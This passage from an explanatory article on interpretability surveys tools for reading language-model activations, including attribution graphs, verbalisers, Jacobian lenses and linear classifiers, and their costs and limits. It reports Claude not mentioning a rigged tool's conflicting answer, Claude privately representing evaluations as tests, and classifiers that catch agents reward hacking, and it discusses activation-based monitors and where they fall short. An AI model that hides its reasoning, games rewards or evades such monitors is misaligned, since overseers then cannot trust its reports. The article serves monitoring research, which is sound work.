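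Even then, a graph takes much longer than 0.1 seconds to produce. The program needs a backward pass for each feature whose incoming arrows it calculates, which takes about a minute for 5,000 features on one chip. Each pass is short because it needs no gradients for the weights and skips the MLP blocks, which hold about 70% of the model's weights. At the time, Anthropic's researchers also needed a few hours to make sense of a graph, even when the prompt had only tens of words.

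Much of the model's behaviour remained unexplained. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement without error terms predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. In a companion study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method holds attention weights constant, it also doesn't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

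The arrows show exact effects within the simplified model. In the original model, changing a feature can also change the attention weights, so researchers test the important arrows by intervening on that model. The method produces one graph per prompt and doesn't assign probabilities to the arrows.

The training may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for the working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with trillions of parameters. He attributes the famous examples of single neurons with several unrelated functions mainly to flaws in an old image model and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to that model's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If the hypothesis holds for language models, researchers could draw graphs of neurons without first training a transcoder.

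### Translating activations into text

Another kind of explainer describes an activation in words. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using question-answer pairs for activations whose content the researchers already know. This restricts the training to facts that someone can label.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the labels by training two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. The verbaliser's basic reward is

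r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. A description therefore earns a high reward if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Nothing in the reward requires readable English, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude.

The main stage of training an explainer for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, took 1.5 days on 16 chips, or 576 chip-hours. During this stage, the share of variance that the reconstruction recovered rose from 38% to 71%. A company may not have to repeat this training after every update, because explainers seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although the researchers didn't study this carefully.

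Descriptions are slow to write because each is about 500 tokens long, and a chip has to read all 15 GB of the example model's weights from memory for every token. At about 3.35 terabytes a second, the speed of the chips Meta used, a description takes at least 2.2 seconds. The chip can write many descriptions at once, but explaining every token of a text still takes about 500 times as much computation as reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for texts of more than about ten thousand tokens. A ten-token answer to a specific question would take only about 0.05 seconds, but the question can influence the answer. In their tests, simple rewordings raised or lowered the scores of question-answering tools by up to ten percentage points.

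The descriptions help researchers form hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

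Individual claims in a description are much less reliable. For a passage about Korean royal records, the verbaliser named a source the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several tokens.

Researchers have to intervene on the model to test whether something in these tools' descriptions caused its output. The descriptions alone can't establish this, because the verbaliser is itself a language model that may infer things the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence. In one experiment, Claude was writing a couplet and the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activation.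 The intervention worked only about half the time. When it did, Claude usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

In another case, a rigged tool gave Claude 492 as the answer to a sum, and Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A circuit-tracing graph supported this. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude read the question, and that this feature outweighed one for the tool's result.

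The tools also don't give calibrated probabilities. The researchers used descriptions of 50 random tokens per conversation to detect whether Claude represented the situation as a test. They flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations Claude's written output never mentioned a test. Flagging 20% of conversations doesn't mean Claude gave a 20% probability to being tested. The researchers would have flagged more conversations if they had checked more tokens, so the figures are useful only for comparisons.

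### Fast readouts and classifiers

Some readouts of activations can be computed within 0.1 seconds. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at each point. The lens uses derivatives averaged over many positions in many texts, so it needs only one matrix per layer to convert an activation into scores for words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and discards the groups with noisy derivatives. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably and still needs only one matrix per layer.

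In the example, applying such a matrix to 1,000 tokens and scoring all 128,000 words takes about 0.003 seconds for one layer and 0.09 seconds for all 32. The result is a list of words rather than a sentence. Because the derivatives are averages, a word on the list may not have affected this particular answer.

A linear classifier is faster still. It calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is an activation and researchers learn w and b from labelled examples. With 4,096 numbers in h, classifying every token of the prompt takes about 8 million operations, half a millionth of a forward pass. Training is quick too, because it needs only one forward pass per labelled prompt. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes classifiers that detect in real time when an AI agent is cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task.

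Researchers can even skip the training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out individual neurons that respond to harmful text. These neurons generally detected such text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A classifier detects a signal that accompanies a behaviour but may not cause it. Researchers can calibrate its scores on labelled data, so that the behaviour is present in about 80% of the cases scored 0.8. But the calibration fails if the behaviour becomes rarer than it was in that data. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of cheating and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest work. If half of the cases involve cheating, 99% of alarms are correct. If only one case in 10,000 does, Bayes' rule shows that about 1% of alarms are correct.

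Companies have started to rely on such tools because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

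### Unfamiliar inputs

A trained explainer returns an answer for any input, including inputs unlike those in its training data. If it was trained on film reviews and is given a contract, its output may not show that the scores are unreliable. CauScale, the amortised method for causal discovery, lost about half of its precision on kinds of relationships missing from its training data.

Occasional checks against a direct method can detect this. Suppose a company runs KernelSHAP on a random 1% of prompts, at 40 seconds each. This adds an average of 0.4 seconds of chip time per explanation, ten times as much as the explainer uses, but the break-even point for one explainer stays close to 300. The checks can run afterwards, so users don't wait for them.

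If the explainer fails on 5% of prompts, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the company checks 1% of explanations, it will produce about 5,900 before it has made 59 checks. If a rare kind of input, such as contracts, makes up one prompt in a thousand, it will produce about 5.9 million before it has checked 59 of that kind. It can check more of the prompts that look unusual or on which an ensemble of explainers disagrees, while keeping some random checks to catch mistakes that all the explainers share.

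The 0.1-second budget also leaves time for a small check on every explanation. The explainer takes 0.04 seconds, and removing the highest-scoring segment and running the model again takes another 0.04. If the output barely changes, the program can warn the user that the score may be wrong or that another segment may carry the same information. This check won't reveal an important segment that the explainer ranked too low, so it doesn't replace the random checks. Patching could provide a similar check for an explainer that ranks attention heads, but the extra run on a contrasting prompt would exceed the budget.

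Descriptions in words have no direct method to compare against, so researchers have to test what a description implies. In the prompt that drew a Russian reply, the obvious clue was the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced it with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.
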